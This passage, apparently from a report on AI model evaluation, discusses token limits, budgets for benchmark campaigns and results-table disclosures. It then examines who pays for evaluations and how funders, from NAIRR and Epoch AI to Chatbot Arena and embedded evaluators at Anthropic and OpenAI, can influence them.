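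For the same reason, a group can measure the effect of token limits by running each model once at the highest limit and saving the length of every answer. It can then calculate the score at any lower limit by marking answers that exceed it wrong. Separate runs at the seven limits in this study allow up to 8,128 output tokens per question in total, while a single run at the highest limit allows 4,096. This method fails if the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain, because the model may then change its approach.

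The limits in this study are low by current standards. The mathematics experiment used earlier for cost estimates averaged more than 15,000 tokens per query. The study also excludes models that keep their reasoning separate from their visible answers, such as OpenAI's o1. The study is good evidence that low limits can reverse a ranking, but a group can't use it to estimate how often that happens at 50,000 tokens.

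### Equal money, equal tokens or each model's best setting

A fair comparison could spend the same amount of money on every model, give each the same number of tokens or run each with the settings that suit it best, but these approaches measure different things.

Equal money suits someone choosing a model to buy. At the July 2026 list prices that Hakimov and colleagues used, 10 cents per question would allow these answer lengths:

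| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens for 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | 4,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | $15.00 | About 6,700 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.00 | 25,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 | About 115,000 |

This comparison gives a cheap model credit for being able to reason longer or try again. But the result depends on prices, which can change overnight and vary between hosts. A model running on a university's own GPUs has no market price, so the group has to choose one.

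Giving each model the same number of tokens is easier to reproduce because price cuts don't affect it, and it suits research on how efficiently models reason. But the same number of tokens holds more text for some models than for others. Averaged across the EU's official languages, Opus 4.8 uses about 50% more tokens per word than the median model in the dialogue-game study. In German it uses 92% more, so 2,000 of its tokens hold roughly as much text as 1,040 of the median model's.

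Using each model's best setting is the right choice when the question is whether any model can do something, such as find a serious security flaw, because a low budget could give false reassurance. But the group has to search for the best setting, and it will probably search more thoroughly for models it knows well. The highest effort is not always best, and Hugging Face notes that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of HAL's comparisons.

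The search for settings should give every model the same number of trials, on questions that do not count towards the final score. *PLURAMATH* chose its settings using one OpenAI model and two Qwen models, then applied them to all 27 models. Most settings made little difference to those three models, so any advantage they gained was probably small, but a setting that suits them might not suit Gemini.

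Readers of a public leaderboard have different needs, so giving every model the same high token limit is a reasonable default. If the group also publishes the length and cost of each answer, readers can work out the results for a lower limit themselves.

### Spending $5,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours

The group should start by writing down the question it wants to answer, because that determines which models it can leave out. If it wants to know how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones on two reasoning benchmarks, leaving out a leading model would distort the answer more than leaving out five small ones.

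It then sets rules for including models and publishes them before seeing any scores. For this question, the rules might be:

- From each of four closed-model companies, include the newest expensive model and the newest cheap one available on a fixed date.
- Include twelve named open-weight models that fit on one node with 640 GB of GPU memory, in a version released by the developer.
- Run the two strongest open-weight models that are too large for that node through their developers' endpoints.

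A size limit alone would have worked badly because it would have excluded GLM-5.1 at 8-bit precision and Kimi K3. The group would then have compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models within the limit. The group also needs to define "strongest" independently of its own results, for example by rank on a named public index on the chosen date.

If answers average 15,000 tokens, then by the earlier cost formula one benchmark costs $375 for an expensive closed model priced at $25 per million output tokens, $75 for a cheap one at $5, and $66 for a large open-weight model at $4.40. These figures leave out input, which adds less than 1%. Running both benchmarks costs $3,600 for the eight closed models and $264 for the two large open-weight ones.

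For the twelve models on the group's own allocation, the GPU times from the earlier sample application give 900 GPU-hours. The whole plan looks like this:

| Use | Money | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| First pass, 100 questions per benchmark | $386 | 90 |
| Remaining 900 questions per benchmark | $3,478 | 810 |
| Failed runs (10% of money, 15% of GPU time) | $386 | 135 |
| Models released later | $750 | 630 |
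| Not yet assigned | $0 | 335 |
| **Total** | **$5,000** | **2,000** |

The first pass lets the group find faults at low cost before paying for the full run. The group checks how many answers hit the token limit, how many have the wrong format and how much each answer costs. A first pass on *PLURAMATH* would have shown that Gemini rarely produced a usable answer. If the group draws the 100 questions at random and finds no fault, it can keep those answers as part of the full run.

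If the first pass shows that one expensive model writes 30,000 tokens per answer instead of 15,000, running it on both benchmarks will cost $1,500, $750 more than planned. The group could drop the model, spend the whole reserve or test every model on fewer questions. Cutting each benchmark to 830 random questions, the same ones for every model, keeps the plan within budget and raises the standard error of a 50% score only from 1.6 to 1.7 points. For this research question, that is much better than losing one of the strongest closed models.

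The group should decide in advance how it will handle such a surprise. Otherwise it may find plausible reasons to drop a model whose early scores look odd, or to rerun one that did worse than expected. It could also stop testing weak models after the first pass, using one of the subset methods described earlier. Those models would stay in the table with their less certain scores.

The $750 reserve pays for testing one new expensive closed model on both benchmarks, or five cheap ones. The reserved GPU time covers three large open-weight models, with 15% set aside for failed runs. It makes sense to set a rule for choosing these models too, such as testing the first new model from each company that meets the original criteria. If the group spends the reserve on whichever release gets the most attention, less prominent developers may never get an entry.

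The remaining 335 GPU-hours would cover reloading each model after the first pass and a second run of the three large open-weight models on one benchmark, which would take 275 GPU-hours. The results table then has to show that those three models were run twice and the closed models once.

### What a results table should disclose

A group should list the models it left out next to the results, with a reason for each. "Too expensive" is more useful with a cost estimate, because another group might have the money or the right credits. Coverage does not show these omissions because it counts only planned runs. The plan above has 22 models and two benchmarks, so completing all 44 combinations gives 100% coverage, even though the rules excluded many other models.

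An invented part of such a table shows how little space this takes:

| Model | Score and standard error | Questions and runs | Cost | Date of run | Provider and precision | Unfinished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | 71% ± 1.4 | 1,000, once | $375 billed | 3 November 2026 | Developer, not disclosed | 2% |
| Open-weight model B | 66% ± 1.3 | 1,000, twice | 183 GPU-hours | 5 November 2026 | Own GPUs, official 8-bit | 4% |
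| Closed model C | Not run | None | $1,900 estimated | None | Developer | None |
| Open-weight model D | Not run | None | Three nodes needed | None | No endpoint from developer | None |

The token limit, the prompt and the scaffold can go above the table if they are the same for every model. Any that differs needs its own column. The model's release date is useful as well as the date of the run, and HAL gives the release date for most of its highlighted entries.

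The cost column should show which figures were billed and which were estimated. In the dialogue-game study, the costs for the three local models are estimates. Hakimov and colleagues warn that a model can look cheap because it breaks the rules and ends its games early. So a low cost is hard to interpret without the share of tasks the model completed.

Showing costs can change which entry looks best. On HAL's airline customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini both scored 56%, but one run cost $42.11 and the other $11.36. On GAIA, Hugging Face reports that one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. HAL plots cost against accuracy and highlights the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on both. The $2,828 agent is far from that frontier, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not show.

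## Who pays for evaluation runs and what payment can influence

Whoever pays for an evaluation can shape it without changing any scores. Money and access determine which models a group can test, how many attempts each model gets, when the results appear and how much the group may publish. The two best-known disputes, over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, were about what developers could see or do before the public could. No one showed in either case that a developer had bought a higher score.

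### Public grants and NAIRR's matching committee

Public programmes put few limits on what a group publishes. NAIRR, the US programme described earlier, requires open results, which makes it hard to hide a bad score. It mainly affects which models groups evaluate, because free GPU time favours open-weight models that fit on the available machines.

Companies can see some of the applications, though. According to Michael and colleagues, the committee that matches successful projects to resources includes a representative of every provider, and in January 2026 the providers were Anthropic, OpenAI and the supercomputing centres. A group that requests credits to compare the two companies' models may therefore show both companies its plan before it runs anything.

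NAIRR applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from its private partners. This protects a group that tests open-weight models on a public supercomputer, but not one that needs credits for closed models. Since NAIRR allows several projects at once, a group could make one hidden request for GPU time and a separate one for credits. The second request would have to explain its purpose but not describe the whole campaign. The protection ends when the award begins, because NAIRR lists every lead researcher on its website with information about the allocation.

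A company that knew about a campaign in advance could tune its next model for the campaign's benchmarks. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this or used its seat to obstruct an evaluation. Michael and colleagues give only two reasons for changing a request at this stage, the reviewers' suggestions and the availability of resources, and they don't mention a veto. Still, an eligible applicant seems to lose nothing by asking to be invisible.

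Companies have a larger role in NAIRR's "Deep Partnerships", where they work directly with researchers on selected projects, with expectations that vary by partnership. This could suit a group developing a new evaluation method, but it's a poor way to fund a comparison of the partner's products with its rivals'.

### Credits, free access and fees from developers

Credits from an AI company make its models cheaper to test. A group with these credits may run that company's models eight times and everyone else's once, which makes the company's scores more precise. If the group reports each model's best run, the extra runs will also tend to raise the company's scores. The group can avoid this by fixing the number of runs per model before it applies for credits.

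Credits give a developer little leverage over a group testing released models, because the group can pay cash instead. In the earlier budget, running 1,000 questions with long reasoning on an expensive closed model cost $375. The developer has more leverage with unreleased models, which a group can't test at any price unless the developer agrees.

METR, a US non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, depends on this kind of agreement for much of its work. It is funded by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses many free tokens from them. Barnes, METR's founder, described an earlier policy of accepting some donations from AI company employees, though not from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

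Early access is probably more important than free tokens. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, the 2.5 billion tokens in HAL's published logs would cost between $5,000 and $25,000. A donor could easily cover that, but only the developer can grant early access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan argues that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because the companies give access voluntarily.

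Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one endpoint with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. If five groups share an endpoint limited to 200,000 tokens a minute for three days, each group gets about 173 million tokens. That is enough for roughly 130 of the 40-step agent rollouts priced earlier, or barely more than one attempt at each task in a 100-task benchmark. The developer can therefore limit how thorough an evaluation is without paying the evaluators or asking them for anything.

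Some developers also pay fees for evaluations. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, among other company contracts. Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies trends in AI. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its own work, mainly public research. Before accepting a partner, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

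Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, and without fees an organisation like it would need donors to fund work that companies use. OpenAI offers to pay outside assessors in money or by covering their model use, and its policy is that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the company, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be agreeable. That influence would be very hard to detect in any single report.

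### Foundations and hosting platforms

Foundation grants can pay for staff as well as closed models from any company. In July 2026, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $600,000 specifically for computing, fifteen times the cost of HAL's original evaluation. In October, the foundation added $22.7 million for general support.

A foundation can influence which subjects get studied, even though it has no product in the results table. Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million of the donations on Epoch AI's list, or 96% of the money for which the list gives an amount. A decision by Coefficient Giving not to renew would therefore be very serious for Epoch AI, whatever its editorial rules.

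Some donors also have a stake in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes AI and semiconductor stocks. These ties are much weaker than a direct contract, but a reader comparing Anthropic's models with its rivals' would reasonably want to know about them.

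Hosting platforms pay for evaluations because leaderboards attract users. Kaggle, which Google owns, introduced Community Benchmarks in January 2026. Researchers can build a benchmark there and run it for free, within a quota, on models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. This helps groups with no budget test closed models from rival companies. But Kaggle chooses which models are available, and its quota limits how many questions and repeats each one gets. Google also competes with the other companies whose models are listed.

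*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a community article on Hugging Face, says that unless someone subsidises outsiders, developers may end up doing most of the reliable testing on expensive benchmarks. It concludes, "Whoever can pay for the evaluation gets to write the leaderboard." That is too strong for question-and-answer benchmarks, where a few thousand dollars can cover a good comparison, but closer to the truth for agent benchmarks with many repeats.

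### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Most of the problems are secret, so it matters a lot who has seen them.

Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Its agreement with OpenAI barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, on 20 December. OpenAI reported that day that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. A revised FrontierMath paper, also dated 20 December, acknowledged OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding until then.

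In January 2025, after a complaint on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI explained the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI was holding back. OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, called the lack of transparency a mistake and wrote that the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

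No one has shown that this access raised OpenAI's scores. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%, compared with the original 25%. But OpenAI had tested a different version in December, and Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used more computing per problem or a different set of problems.

A better test is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on problems OpenAI has never seen. Epoch AI did this in January 2026 for Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. If OpenAI's access had helped much, the model should have done better on the first group. But the held-back problems may have been easier, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage.

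The funding clearly affected timing, because OpenAI could run the benchmark privately and announce a high score four months before Epoch AI published its own figure for o3. The secrecy clause also stopped contributors from deciding whether they wanted to write problems for an AI company.

Epoch AI has since committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its funding page lists OpenAI as a client for FrontierMath's development and for an audit of its data in 2026. The page also lists a 2026 evaluation for Google DeepMind, which hired Epoch AI to test a system on a benchmark that its rival OpenAI had commissioned. The page gives amounts for most donations but none for company contracts, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch AI's income comes from the developers it evaluates.

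### Chatbot Arena and private testing

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their match-ups.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million match-ups between 243 models on Chatbot Arena. It found that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

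Private testing can raise a rating through luck alone. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes. The standard error of each rating is about 6 points, and the highest-rated version will on average be rated about 13 points too high. That amounts to 2 extra wins in every 100 match-ups, which could move a model up several places when the leaders have similar ratings.

Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger gain, about 100 points from testing ten versions. With thousands of votes per version, luck can't produce a gain that large. Voters would have to like some versions more than others, and the company would then be choosing partly a better model and partly one that suits this particular leaderboard. Arena data could help the company fit a model to the leaderboard. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on that data more than doubled a model's win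 rate on ArenaHard, a related test that uses a judge model instead of human voters.

The operators replied that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. They argued that a company was not treated unfairly if another chose to submit more versions. They also disputed the paper's figures for open-weight models and pointed out that ArenaHard and Arena are different evaluations.

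Letting every company submit many versions is a weak defence when only a few have the staff to prepare 27. The published rating could also mislead, as it did with Llama 4. Meta advertised a rating near the top of the leaderboard, but it belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked about thirty places lower. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

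*The Leaderboard Illusion* has its own conflict of interest because several of its authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed that Cohere had also tested models privately. Their main finding doesn't depend on trusting them, because Arena's operators confirmed the private testing and mostly disputed its effect.

Arena began as a university project that ran on grants and donations. Its founders turned it into a company in spring 2025 and raised $100 million that May, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. The company raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and it reported annualised sales of about $30 million in December 2025.

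Investors can fund far more testing than a university could. For example, $30 million would pay for 750 evaluations the size of HAL's original one. But Arena now earns money from some of the developers it ranks, and they might leave if they disliked its rules. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as Arena, so it could gain from the success of all three. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for the number of private tests behind each public score, though none of this shows that Arena has changed a ranking for a customer or investor.

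### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, the largest developers began giving outside evaluators much deeper access. These evaluators examine training, safeguards and company decisions as well as benchmark scores. A university group can still learn from their contracts what terms developers will accept.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies laptops and office space | Six staff with access similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
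| Accenture at Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic | Embedded staff who test models and safeguards | No common standard yet |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | METR takes no company money; payment of the others is unclear | A scope agreed with each evaluator | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Auditors under the White House Accord, due by 31 December 2026 | Presumably the companies that hire them | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

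Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out METR's terms. The redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out OpenAI's terms. The right to request a delay could matter a lot, because a finding that appears two months after a release can't affect anyone's decision to use the model at launch.

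Two METR publications from 5 November show how redaction works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, say that evidence had been redacted, and describe what kinds.

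The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), partly disagrees with Anthropic. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models available in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the terms let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, but readers could not check all the evidence behind it, as they could with a benchmark that published every answer.

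In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and relies on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would usually have to step aside. METR's November review, published seven weeks later, is decent evidence that these ties do not prevent criticism, but it does not resolve the concern about access.

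Accenture's ties to Anthropic are mainly commercial, and it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money.

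Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. If its whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the contract, but Faculty, the specialist business within it that leads the work, might find that much harder.

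A ban on evaluators owning shares in developers also does not cover developers' investments in evaluators. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, and Goodfire now has access to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Goodfire may handle this well, but a fair disclosure rule would cover investments in both directions.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline set by the US government. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

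In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The problem is smaller for benchmark campaigns, where another group can check a score by rerunning the same questions.

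### Who should pay

It seems fair to ask AI developers to pay for evaluations, since they have the money and profit when a respected outsider tests their products. Most large companies already pay for their own financial audits. But a company that pays an evaluator usually chooses it too, and may choose one it expects to be lenient. Evaluators who know this have a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be.

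Pollution audits provide good experimental evidence for this worry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

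The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI evaluation also differs in having few qualified evaluators. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and assigning evaluators at random from a list of five would not make them much more independent of the companies. Repeating a sample of the measurements would be easy to do in AI evaluation, however. A second group could rerun 50 questions from each paid evaluation for a few dollars and compare the answers.

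Public funding avoids the conflict of interest but has other drawbacks. Scientists compete for the same GPUs, and many would object to using them for free product tests for some of the world's richest companies. Testing closed models with public money is even harder to defend, because the money goes to the developers. In the earlier example, testing eight closed models on four benchmarks cost about $5,600, all of which would go to the four companies being tested.

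Benchmark campaigns are small by the standards of a supercomputer, which weakens the objection about GPU time. DeltaAI's 456 H100s provide about 4 million GPU-hours a year if they run constantly. Reserving 1% of that for evaluation would cover eleven campaigns like the one in the sample application, which tests 20 open-weight models on four benchmarks. A standing allocation would also let groups test a new model in its first week instead of waiting months for a decision. Someone would still have to choose which groups get access, and large agent or training-based benchmarks could exhaust the allocation quickly.

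For closed models, a pooled fund looks more promising: several developers would pay into it, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and benchmarks. A small version has existed since October 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. A pool doesn't have to be large to support public benchmarks. One per cent of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest through the Accenture partnership would be $2 million, enough for fifty evaluations at the cost of HAL's.

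Contributors could still influence a pooled fund by threatening to leave it. A compulsory fee would prevent that, since developers would have to pay whether or not they liked the results. But it would require a law, or at least a condition that governments attach to something developers want, such as public contracts. It would also need rules for developers in other countries, including the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open-weight models.

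For now, credits are the most practical form of developer support for a university group. They are fairly safe if the company gets no say over publication and the group would run the same tests without them. A group that relies on a single donor may have to drop that donor's models or abandon the campaign if the credits stop. With credits from four rival companies and some cash, it could lose any one source and continue.

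The best arrangement probably depends on the type of model. Public allocations suit open-weight models, because the GPUs already exist and no money goes to the developer. Pooled money or credits suit released closed models. For unreleased models, who pays matters less than having a right of access that the developer can't withdraw after a critical report. No voluntary agreement can fully guarantee that right.

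### Funding terms to insist on

A small group can't negotiate much over a $1,000 credit grant, but it can turn the grant down and pay for the runs itself. For anything larger, it should get these terms in writing before work starts:

- **Disclosure.** The group can name the payer and describe the support from the first day, including to the people who write its questions.
- **Publication.** The group can publish every score. The payer can correct factual errors and ask for redactions only in categories listed in the contract, within a fixed period such as 14 days.
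- **Redactions.** The group can say that it removed something and whether its conclusions depend on it.
- **Test questions.** The payer gets no answer key and agrees not to train on any questions it sees. The group keeps some questions that no developer has seen.
- **Private tests.** Every developer gets the same number of private tests, and the group publishes how many each one used. The published score belongs to the version that the public can use.
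- **Payment.** The amount is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the results. The payer can't cancel unused money or credits because of a bad score.
- **Access.** The contract states the testing period and rate limit, and both are large enough for the planned runs. If the developer cuts either one, the group can say so next to the results.
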